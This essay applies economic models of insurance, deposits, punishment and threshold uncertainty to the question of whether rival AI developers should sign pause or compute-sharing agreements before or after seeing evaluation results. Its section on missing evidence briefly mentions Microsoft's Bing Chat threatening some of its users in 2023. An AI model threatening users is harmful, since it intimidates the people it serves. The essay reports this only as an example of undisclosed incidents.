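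A binding contract protects insurance from later news. But if people can leave, news can do harm even when it reveals nothing about who will be lucky. *Policy Announcements and Welfare* (Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg, 2009) shows this with a two-period example.

In the neighbours' example, one neighbour has 100 units this year and the other has 25. Next year they will face the same gamble, but there is also an even chance of a flood that leaves both with nothing. They care about both years equally and can make binding promises about next year. But this year's lucky neighbour can refuse and face both years alone.

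Without a forecast, the lucky neighbour will give up as much as 16 units this year in return for a guaranteed 84 units next year if there is no flood. With a forecast, the lucky neighbour will give up 23 units if a flood is ruled out, because the guarantee is then worth more, and nothing if a flood is predicted, because the guarantee is then worthless. This cuts the average transfer from 16 units to just under 12. The forecast leaves the lucky neighbour no better or worse off on average but hurts the unlucky one, so two neighbours who didn't yet know which of them would be lucky would both prefer no forecast.

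Suppose two developers agree that whichever one leads each generation of models will share its chips with the other. If they then learn that the next generation will be the last, perhaps because a government plans to take over the industry, the current leader will lose its reason to keep sharing.

Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg also applied their theory to central banks that announce inflation targets in advance. In a model fitted to the American economy, the announcements weakened risk-sharing, and the resulting harm equalled 18 per cent of what people would gain from eliminating economy-wide fluctuations.

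Public news can also strengthen an arrangement that its members are free to leave, as it does in Denderski and Stoltenberg's model when countries have good private forecasts of their own income. The country most tempted to leave is one doing well now that privately expects to do well again. Suppose its private forecast is right 90 per cent of the time and a public forecast is right 80 per cent of the time. If the public forecast agrees with the private one, the country's chance of another good year rises from 90 to 97 per cent. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 69 per cent. Bad public news therefore reduces the temptation to leave much more than good public news increases it.

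A country without a private forecast would move from 50 per cent to either 80 or 20, so the two effects would be the same size and early news would do net harm, as it usually does. In one of Denderski and Stoltenberg's numerical examples, better public forecasts did harm when private forecasts were right 60 per cent of the time, made little difference at 70 per cent and helped at 80 per cent. AI developers know a lot about their own unreleased models, so publishing results could help keep developers in an existing agreement.

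### How life insurers keep their healthy customers

Insurers have long dealt with customers who can leave after good news. Someone who stays healthy can find a cheaper policy elsewhere, while someone who falls ill will stay. One remedy is front-loading, which means charging more at the start of a contract than the current risk costs, so that a customer who leaves later forfeits the extra payment.

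Suppose insuring a customer costs $1,000 in the first year. By the second year, half the customers are healthy and cost $500 each to insure, and the other half are ill and cost $2,500. Competing insurers will offer the healthy customers a policy for $500, so their current insurer can't charge them more than that. Any help for the ill has to come from money that everyone paid in the first year.

| First-year premium | Second year, if healthy | Second year, if ill |
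|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| $1,500 | $500 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | $500 | $500 |

The average customer pays $2,500 over the two years in every row, ignoring interest. With the highest first-year premium, falling ill no longer raises the price and a healthy customer has no reason to leave, but customers need twice as much money at the start.

Real contracts follow this pattern. *The Role of Commitment in Dynamic Contracts* (Hendel and Lizzeri, 2000) studied life insurance policies using data that showed every future premium. It found front-loading in all types of contract, and estimated that long-term policies with level premiums removed almost all reclassification risk. The published version (2003) reports that customers were less likely to drop the more front-loaded policies. These policies also cost less in total over the period of cover, which makes sense if they kept more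 of the healthy customers.

Healthy people drop their life insurance when the reward for keeping it ends. Many policies charge a level premium for 10 or 15 years and then become much more expensive. According to ThinkAdvisor's *When Term Life Policyholders Leave the Level-Premium Bubble* (2021), customers aged 60 and over who keep their policies after the increase are at least twice as likely to die as they were during the level-premium period.

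Front-loading does not always retain customers so well. American long-term care insurance is heavily front-loaded because customers typically buy it at about 67, and those who enter a nursing home typically do so about 15 years later. Most policies pay nothing to a customer who cancels, yet customers cancel about 7 per cent of policies each year.

Finkelstein, McGarry and Sufi (2005), in *Dynamic Inefficiencies in Insurance Markets*, examined who drops long-term care insurance. They used data from a national survey of older Americans from 1995 to 2000 on 3,649 people who had a policy or had once dropped one, including 987 who had dropped one. About 7 per cent of the whole group later entered a nursing home. After adjusting for age, sex and the health measures that insurers use, they found that people who had dropped a policy were 2.5 percentage points less likely to enter a nursing home than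 those who had kept theirs, a difference of about 35 per cent.

Losing cover probably doesn't explain why people who dropped their insurance used nursing homes less. A quarter of them had bought another policy, and Finkelstein and colleagues found that this group was no more likely to enter a nursing home than those left without insurance. But good news about health can't explain every departure. Many customers left soon after buying, before they could have learned much, and those who left were poorer on average. Koijen, Lee and Van Nieuwerburgh (2022) found in *Aggregate Lapsation Risk* that customers also drop more life insurance policies in economic downturns. An AI developer might likewise leave an agreement because it was running out of money and needed a product to sell, even if it was behind.

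Private health insurance in Germany, which covers about a tenth of the population, combines front-loading with legal protection. An insurer assesses customers' health when they join and can't later raise their premiums for becoming ill. Young customers pay more than their care costs, and the insurer saves the difference to pay for their care in old age. Until 2009, customers who switched insurers left these savings behind. Those with newer contracts can take part of the money with them, which makes competition easier but gives healthy customers less reason to stay. A developer's deposit would have the same problem, because a generous refund for leaving would defeat its purpose.

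Front-loading also suits some customers better than others. *The Welfare Effects of Long-Term Health Insurance Contracts*, by Handel, Hendel and Whinston, examines contracts that bind the insurer but let the customer leave. For people with steady incomes, these contracts came close to ideal insurance. People who expected to earn much more later gained less, because they had to pay extra when they could least afford it, and they preferred community rating. A young AI company that puts all its money into chips is in much the same position as this second group.

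Customers tied to long-term insurance policies also risk being exploited by their insurers, a "hold-up problem" that Paluszynski and Yu (2022) model in *Commitment versus flexibility and sticky prices*. A developer with a large deposit at stake would face a similar risk if its rival could decide whether it had broken the rules.

### What could a developer stake?

A deposit works like an insurance premium paid up front. *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) studies insurance in which people put money into escrow, an account held by an outsider, before they learn their income. Anyone who leaves loses the deposit.

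Suppose the neighbours who gamble every year care 80 per cent as much about each year as about the one before, which is not quite enough to make equal sharing last by itself. Karaivanov's condition implies that a deposit of about 9 units each year would make it last, even though the lucky neighbour has to give up 37.5 units. If they gambled only once, the deposit would have to be the full 37.5 units, because the lucky neighbour would have no future insurance to lose.

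AI developers may be closer to the one-off case. In the earlier restraint example, a leader could expect 8 from racing and 5 from keeping an equal agreement, out of a prize of 10. To keep it in the agreement, the penalty for leaving would have to be at least 3, nearly a third of the prize. No company can put profits from AGI into escrow before it has earned them. Forethought notes this problem and adds that most common-law courts will not generally recognise a transfer of income from a contract that doesn't yet exist.

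Computing power might make a better deposit because developers already have it. Two developers could place some of their chips with an independent operator, which would run both companies' work while they kept the agreement. If one left, the operator would give its share to the other. The company that left would lose something valuable and also find it harder to race. If losing the chips cut the leading developer's expected gain from 8 to below 5 when it raced, it would have no reason to leave. Anthropic's rental from SpaceX doesn't work as this kind of deposit, because SpaceX is a competitor.

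Developers could also exchange shares on the day they sign. The leader would then have no later payment to refuse, because its rival would already own part of it. But the leader could still dilute that stake by issuing new shares, or move its best work into another company. Exchanging shares also would not directly make either company pause, although each would have less to gain from beating the other.

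A deposit can't solve the problem of hidden information. In Karaivanov's model, people who can hide a high income can claim to be poor, stay in the scheme and collect a payment. The deposit makes no difference to them because everyone pays it before learning their income. A developer that concealed its lead could do the same, so a deposit is useful only if someone can check what each developer has built.

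Penalties require less money up front but work only if they are large enough and someone can collect them. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is $1 million, about what Anthropic may pay SpaceX for 14 minutes of computing power once all the capacity is available. A fine of that size might embarrass a leading developer, but it wouldn't offset the profits from breaking a pause.

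Forethought suggests several other ways to enforce a deal. It has great powers chiefly in mind, but some could work for companies:

- The parties could grow in step, so that neither ever gains enough from one breach to win outright. Each would need to see what the other has and to value future cooperation. In AI, this might mean raising both companies' limits on computing power together.
- They could agree for a fixed period and then renegotiate. Forethought compares this with the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. The danger is that both would race to be in the strongest position when the period ended.
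- They could give AI systems the authority to enforce the terms, even against the party that built them. Each side would still have to check that the other's system worked as promised.
- They could create an independent enforcer together, or merge some of their operations. If two developers trained their most dangerous models in a joint venture, neither could easily walk away with the results.

Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these could work, but great powers and AI developers have yet to try most of them. Staged renegotiation is the easiest to arrange but may lose the most insurance, because if the results come out before the parties renegotiate, the leader can demand better terms as if there had been no first agreement.

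### Can rivals punish a broken promise?

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a model to test whether developers could punish one another. The model has 100 players who repeatedly compete in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well. Safe players pay for precautions. Unsafe players skip them and advance 1.5 times as fast, but risk a disaster that wipes out all their gains.

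At that speed, unsafe play is better for the group if the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, players learn to play safely without any rules. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the group would do better if everyone played safely, but individual players tend to play unsafely.

Han and colleagues then let two players promise each other to be safe. A player who keeps the promise can slow down a partner who breaks it, but loses some speed too. Players can also refuse to promise, and nobody punishes those who refuse for being unsafe. But many careful players stop being careful with anyone who refuses, so refusing brings no advantage over those rivals.

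Voluntary promises made unsafe play less common in the middle range, especially when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher only a little. Punishing all unsafe play discouraged risks that were worth taking when the chance of disaster was low, and voluntary promises avoided this problem. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some players promised to be safe and then broke their word. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

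No developer in this model starts with a lead, so it can't show whether a developer that turns out to be ahead would stay. The punishment may also be hardest to carry out when developers most need it, because a company that has fallen behind may have no way to slow the leader down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents another model, in which mechanisms that bind firms to their promises can improve welfare in some circumstances but not all.

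### Racing as the punishment

A trailing developer can always threaten to stop holding back. Fudenberg and Koh show when this threat is enough to make two firms hold back without a contract. Each firm advances only as fast as safety does, but if it sees that the other has gone faster, it races at full speed forever, which exposes both to disaster.

The threat works only if firms discover cheating soon enough. When new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. The following values show how long the lag can be.

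| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Rate at which disaster strikes while capability is ahead of safety (the hazard) | 0.15 |
| r | Rate at which firms discount future profits | 0.3 |
| α | Rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits | 0.5 |
| β | Rate at which a rival's progress lowers them | 0.3 |
| g | Speed at which safety improves, where the fastest a firm can develop is 1 | 0.5 |
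| L | Lag between developing a capability and deploying it | Varies |

If both firms keep pace with safety, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β), or 0.1. There is no risk of disaster, so the value of pacing, measured against current profits, is

1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

Now suppose that one firm secretly races. Once it starts to deploy its extra capability, it has L units of time before its rival's response reaches the market. During that time its profits grow at 0.35, but discounting and the risk of disaster reduce their value at a combined rate of 0.45, so the value shrinks at a net rate of 0.10. After the response arrives, both firms are racing and the value shrinks at 0.25. Adding the two periods together gives

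10(1 − e^(−0.1L)) + 4e^(−0.1L) = 10 − 6e^(−0.1L).

With no lag, cheating is worth 4, which is less than pacing, so a firm prefers to keep pacing. Cheating is worth 4.57 with a lag of 1 and 5.56 with a lag of 3. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 1.8. At longer lags, each firm would rather cheat, so the firms stop pacing.

The limit depends heavily on how dangerous it is to race:

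| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | 1.8 |
| 0.20 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 or above | Any |

Convincing evidence of danger can therefore keep firms in an agreement even when monitoring is slow. In Lepetyuk and Stoltenberg's example, bad news about a shared risk weakened the deal because staying in it protected nobody from the flood, whereas firms that pace themselves do avoid the danger they have learned about.

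If one unit of time in this example is a year, the firms can tolerate a lag of almost 22 months. But the limit falls to about nine and a half weeks if profits, discounting and danger all change ten times as fast. METR took 47 days to publish its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2, so publication delays could use up much of that time.

When the hazard is moderate, pacing and racing are both stable outcomes, and a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead can slow down until the other catches up. Slowing down is the leader's better choice if the rival would then pace itself too. But if the rival would keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once, so the leader races. A public agreement could help by giving each firm reason to expect the other to pace itself,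 even if no court would enforce it.

The calculation also assumes that the firms start level and that their deployed models are no further ahead than safety allows. If safety research is too far behind, the leader would rather race permanently than wait for it to catch up. The threat of a race is therefore least useful when safety research is far behind AI capabilities.

### The same fact before and after signing

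In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm catches a rival cheating by finding out how capable the rival's newest system is. This information helps support an agreement after it is signed, but if two developers had it before signing an insurance agreement, it would show them who was ahead and make it harder to agree.

If developers are free to withdraw after signing, one that learns it is ahead could still undermine the agreement by leaving. Developers might therefore ask an outside evaluator to report whether each company has kept its promises without revealing how their models compare. This would be easiest if the promises concerned something other than capability, such as a limit on computing power or a date before which they wouldn't train a larger model. A capability threshold reveals more, because when one company's pause is announced, everyone learns which company reached the threshold first.

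Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, as METR now does, could shorten or remove the lag. Developers need to settle the terms of that access when they sign, since a company that later wanted to cheat would have reason to refuse it. The evaluator would also need to be able to report a breach quickly and without the company's permission.

### Would the law allow a binding agreement?

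Ordinary contracts hold because a court will enforce them. But American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally won't enforce terms that break it. A promise between rivals to delay new products might break that law. If so, the leading developer could leave by arguing that the promise was never legally binding.

The companies already face a lawsuit over much less than a formal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so the companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work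 need not wait for one.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies judge which agreements the government wouldn't challenge. It wouldn't necessarily stop customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did, and it wouldn't make a court enforce a promise to pause.

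An insurance agreement would probably be harder to defend legally than a shared safety standard. Developers could argue that a joint testing rule protects the public. But if they also promised to share profits or chips with whoever fell behind, each would have less reason to compete, and customers could reasonably object. Firms that pace themselves because they fear a race, without agreeing to do so, face less legal risk, though the September lawsuit shows that plaintiffs may still allege an agreement.

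A law requiring every developer to pause at a certain threshold would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another. It would also bind a leading developer that wanted to leave, at least within the country that passed it. So far, governments and companies have taken only some of the necessary steps.

| Device | What a leader would face if it left | Position in late 2026 |
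|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Loss of money held in escrow | Proposal |
| Chips held by a third party | Loss of computing power | Proposal |
| Penalties | Fines or damages | California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but leading developers have announced no penalties payable to one another |
| Staged renegotiation | Loss of the next stage of the deal | Proposal |
| Monitoring by outsiders | Early discovery, and perhaps a race | Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to enforce a joint agreement |
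| Binding law | Legal action by the government | California, New York and the European Union regulate advanced AI, but none appears to require rival developers to pause together |

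## When is it better to wait for the results?

A developer may have honest reasons for wanting to see its test results before signing anything. The results might help it make better decisions or write a better threshold, and alarming results might make its rivals more willing to sign. An early agreement can provide some of these benefits too.

### Making use of the news

In *The Two Faces of Information*, Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021) weigh the benefit of being able to prepare against the loss of insurance. In their model, everyone owns equipment without knowing how productive it will be. People can spread the risk by selling shares in their own equipment and buying shares in everyone else's. If they learn how productive their equipment is, they can adjust how much they work.

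Public information lets people choose their hours well, but it stops them from trading. Once everyone knows what a machine will produce, buyers will pay only that amount minus the cost of working with unfamiliar equipment, so owners do better to keep their machines. If people dislike risk enough, the information does more harm than good when

a ÷ c < F × (1 − a) ÷ k.

Here a is labour's share in production, c measures how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant, and k is the cost of using other people's equipment. F lies between ¾ and 1 and rises with people's dislike of risk.

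In one of Gaballo and Ordoñez's examples, a is 0.66, c is 2.4 and k is 1, so information is harmful when F is above about 0.81. Their formula implies that people would need a risk aversion of about 4.6 for information to harm them. By comparison, the great powers' logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1, and the neighbours' square-root utility has a risk aversion of ½. Less risk-averse people would be better off informed, though Gaballo and Ordoñez add that some of their assumptions favour information.

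Developers can also adjust to evaluation results. A developer that learns its model is weak at software engineering might concentrate on medicine, and one that finds a dangerous ability can improve its security before a thief or careless employee causes harm.

However, the people in this model can't sign contracts before they learn how productive their equipment is. When Gaballo and Ordoñez allow payments that depend on each machine's productivity, information always helps. To see why, suppose that either neighbour can rescue belongings worth 10 units if they learn in time that their own house will burn, and so ends up with 35 units instead of 25.

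| What happens | Expected utility for each neighbour |
|---|---|
| No contract and no news | 7.5 |
| Equal split, no news | 7.91 |
| News, then no contract | 7.96 |
| Equal split, then news | 8.22 |

The neighbours do best by signing first and hearing the news afterwards. If they could have only the insurance or the news, they would choose the news, provided it saved at least 8.8 units. The benefit of better decisions is therefore a reason to run tests early, but not a reason for developers to put off signing.

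An owner who has agreed to share everything equally keeps only half of what they rescue and may not bother, so the contract would have to require a reasonable effort. An early AI agreement could also do harm if it fixed decisions that should depend on the results, for example by committing both companies to one method of making models safe.

### Writing a threshold too soon

Many people who want to wait are worried about bad rules. During the debate over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, several researchers, investors and politicians called for "evidence-based" policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes many of them. Seventeen researchers argued that the more a policy commits a government, the better the evidence of risk should be. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to find out what AI adds to the risks of existing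 computer systems before writing new rules. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, also asked for rules based on evidence and science.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three prominent advocates of this approach, have since updated their case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that most tests of this ability use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that models do much worse on open-ended work. When they asked AI agents to produce research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If their argument is right, a threshold based on checkable tasks could make developers pause long before AI could do research by itself.

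Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore put more weight on making society resilient, which would help even if some developers never signed an agreement.

If-then commitments partly address this objection. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued during the SB 1047 debate that such commitments are evidence-based because they impose no restrictions until a test finds a dangerous capability. If governments waited for a model to cross the threshold and then took two years to pass a law, they might act too late.

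The evidence may also never arrive unless someone requires it. Casper and colleagues point out that companies decide what to disclose about their own systems. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, but Microsoft never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its next launch. Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for rules that would help people find and study risks. Governments could adopt these rules before they agree on how large the risks are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that well-designed policy can speed up the research that later policy will need.

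Casper and colleagues also warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. An AI developer that privately expects to be ahead has a similar motive to ask for more evidence. Rivals would be right to wonder whether delay is the aim, though having that motive doesn't make the request wrong.

### When nobody can describe the danger yet

A conditional promise works only if the parties can specify the condition. Transformer concedes that nobody knew enough in 2024 to write specific thresholds into law, because researchers were unsure which abilities to look for, how to test for them and what precautions would work. Anthropic, for example, revised its thresholds within about a year of publishing them.

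As an example with invented numbers, suppose two developers can promise now to pause at a certain threshold. If the threshold is right, the pause saves each of them 4; if it is wrong, they pause for nothing and each loses 2. Evidence will later show whether the threshold is right, but by then the developers will also know who is ahead and may fail to agree.

If the chance that the threshold is right is 60 per cent, signing now is worth

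0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6

to each developer. Waiting avoids the useless pause, so it is worth 2.4 if the developers are sure to agree later. They should wait only if the chance of a late agreement is more than two in three. The last column of the table supposes that an early agreement lets an outside arbiter cancel the pause, and that the arbiter catches half of the mistakes.

| Chance that the threshold is right | Value of signing now | Chance of late agreement needed to justify waiting | The same, with an arbiter |
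|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | 25% | 63% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 67% | 83% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 88% | 94% |

The case for waiting is strong when a threshold would be little better than a guess and no one could correct it later. Forethought suggests how parties could agree in advance on a person or system to make such corrections. In its example, two people with different moral views choose a question, a date and a future AI model, which will answer the question if it first passes agreed tests of fairness and rigour. Developers could similarly ask an independent evaluator to decide when a model has become too dangerous, instead of trying to list every dangerous ability today.

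But this gives the arbiter a lot of power, and a leader that dislikes the decision will say the arbiter misread the evidence. The oil companies argued for years over data they could all see. Developers could reduce the temptation by having the arbiter set the threshold before seeing any company's scores.

### When alarming results help

News about who is ahead makes it harder to agree on insurance, but news about danger can make a joint pause more attractive to everyone. For example, the White House Accord followed several alarming disclosures, though it didn't require anyone to pause.

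Economists who study climate treaties have compared negotiations held before and after countries learn what they stand to gain. In 1998, Na and Shin modelled three countries that start out alike and later discover that cutting emissions benefits some more than others. They found that the countries cooperate better if they negotiate before they find out. Kolstad and Ulph also found that learning before a treaty usually leaves countries worse off as a group. Finus and Pintassilgo showed in 2013 that this holds mainly when learning reveals differences between countries, and that payments between them can undo much of the harm.

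Suppose a treaty costs each of three countries 6 and takes effect only if all of them sign. It brings each country a benefit of 8 on average, so before they learn more, each expects to gain 2 by signing.

If they then learn that their benefits are 4, 8 and 12, the first country refuses, because it would lose 2. The treaty fails unless another country pays it at least that much. But suppose the benefit is the same for every country and is equally likely to be 4 or 12. Countries that wait will sign only if the benefit is 12. That gives each an average gain of 3, compared with 2 if they sign before they know, because they avoid the treaty when it isn't worth having.

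### Does it help to know where the danger begins?

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested how different kinds of uncertainty affect cooperation. They divided 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips. A student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15 from a separate fund.

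Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but they were free to break these pledges. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, or that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

| What the group didn't know | Average total proposed | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
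| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Number of chips needed | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when students were uncertain about the threshold, but not when they were uncertain only about the size of the loss. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, a student can avoid a €15 loss by spending €1. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The student who pays €1 for that chip gets back only 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and the usual 5, even though the group as a whole gains €2.

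By this reasoning, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with five ranges and 500 students.

| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
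| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down about where the researchers expected. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. The results for 150 chips and for the widest range match the earlier experiment so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that groups did especially badly when, much like AI developers, they didn't know even the odds of each possible threshold.

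These experiments suggest that it is better to learn where the danger begins before trying to cooperate, but the information may need to be very precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) studied warnings that arrive partway through a game. Groups of six had ten rounds to collect enough money to prevent a disaster. Some groups knew they needed $120. The rest knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

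| Information | Groups that collected at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exact target from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Range narrowed to $84–$156 | 40% |
| Range narrowed to $108–$132 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half. The success rate rose from 30 to 70 per cent, but with only ten groups in each condition, the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

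A warning can also come too late. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell told groups halfway through the experiment that they would probably need 150 tokens instead of 100. The groups then contributed much more, but only 36 per cent reached 150 after the more precise warning and 28 per cent after the less precise one. By comparison, 64 per cent of groups that always knew the target was 150 reached it, as did 28 per cent of those given a range of 100 to 200 from the start. Each group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so groups that started slowly had little chance to catch up.

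AI evaluations are not nearly this precise. METR's time horizon estimates could be off by more than a factor of two, and nobody knows which time horizon would be dangerous. If developers wait for tests to locate the threshold, they may cross it before the tests find it.

The players also had no way to bind themselves. With a threshold between 100 and 200, the group would have done best by buying 200 chips, and an enforceable promise to buy 20 each would have achieved this without more information. All the players were alike, so learning the threshold couldn't reveal who was ahead. The experiments therefore show that information about the danger helps people who can't make binding agreements, but not that people who can make them should wait.

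Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the incentives if scientists can't remove the uncertainty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join even if they didn't know exactly how much damage the atmosphere could take. Governments could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to developers that refuse to join a safety agreement.

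### Early deals that people come to regret

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people may sign before they are wise enough to judge them. They may later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew when they signed. Societies stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts for this reason.

In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and had no experience of shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A young AI company that needs money might similarly promise away future profits or computing power without understanding what they will be worth.

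Forethought proposes several safeguards. Parties might have to show that they understand a deal before they can sign it. The deal could expire after a fixed period or cover only certain resources. A court or a trusted AI model could cancel it if one side had made a serious mistake. Society could also limit how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources.

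A deal that limits how much either side must give up can still provide much of the benefit. Suppose the lucky neighbour never has to hand over more than 10 of their 100 units. The neighbours then end up with 90 and 35 units, which gives each an expected utility of 7.70, compared with 7.5 without a deal and 7.91 with an equal split. They get about half the benefit of full insurance with little more than a quarter of the transfer, because the first few units help the unlucky neighbour most. Two developers that were nervous about an early deal could therefore start with a small one.

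Expiry dates need more care, because a leader can simply wait for an agreement to lapse.

Grounds for cancelling a deal are even riskier, because the developer that turns out to be ahead will want to call the agreement a mistake. Forethought recognises that judges would have to tell real mistakes from ordinary regret. One solution would be a review period that ended before the tests began, so that either developer could ask to cancel the deal but neither would know whether it was ahead.

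These safeguards protect the people who sign, but an agreement between leading developers could also affect customers, smaller companies and the public, who have no say in it. Forethought's argument for early deals depends on nobody else being worse off, and a pause that also kept new competitors out of the market might harm some of these groups. Forethought therefore leans towards allowing the safest kinds of deal first and adding others gradually.

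### Paying the leader to agree

If developers wait, a laggard may still be able to pay the leader to hold back. In the earlier restraint example, the leader wanted at least 3 of the 5 that the laggard would receive from a pause. To pay that in its own shares, the laggard would have to give the leader 60 per cent of the company, which would look a lot like a takeover. If evidence showed that the danger was twice as great, the payment would fall to 1, or 20 per cent of the laggard's shares.

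The laggard could also compensate the leader with computing power. Anthropic's rental from SpaceX shows that rival developers can transfer it on a very large scale. The laggard could provide the chips month by month and stop if the leader broke the agreement, which would give the leader a reason to keep to it. But the leader might use the chips to improve its position for when the pause ended, so the laggard would want to restrict how the leader used them.

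A payment is most realistic when there are only two or three developers, they roughly agree on who is ahead, and the one that is behind has something valuable to hand over now. Competition authorities would also have to allow it.

Even if a late payment would succeed, developers that expect the leader to end up with 9 and the laggard with 1 have a strong reason to race for the lead before the tests, and may neglect safety to get it. If they had already signed an equal split that they couldn't leave, each would get 5 whichever was ahead, so neither would gain by winning.

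### Choosing the order

It may be better for developers to settle some parts of an agreement before they see the results and other parts afterward.

| | Agreeing first does better if | Waiting does better if |
|---|---|---|
| What the results will reveal | They will mainly show who is ahead | They will mainly show how great the danger is for everyone |
| Quality of the threshold | Developers can describe the danger now, or trust an arbiter to judge it later | The threshold would be a guess that nobody could correct, and a needless pause would be expensive |
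| Time to respond | A warning may come too late to act on | Developers could still negotiate and take precautions after a warning |
| Payments | The laggard would have little to offer the leader | The laggard can pay, and both agree on the size of the lead |
| Enforcement | The leader would lose more by leaving than by staying | An early promise wouldn't hold, but the danger would make the leader willing to sign later |

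Two developers could agree now on how to share computing power and who will test their models, and let an evaluator set the exact danger threshold as evidence came in. The developer that turned out to be ahead might still dispute the evaluator's decision, but the two would already have agreed on how to share computing power.
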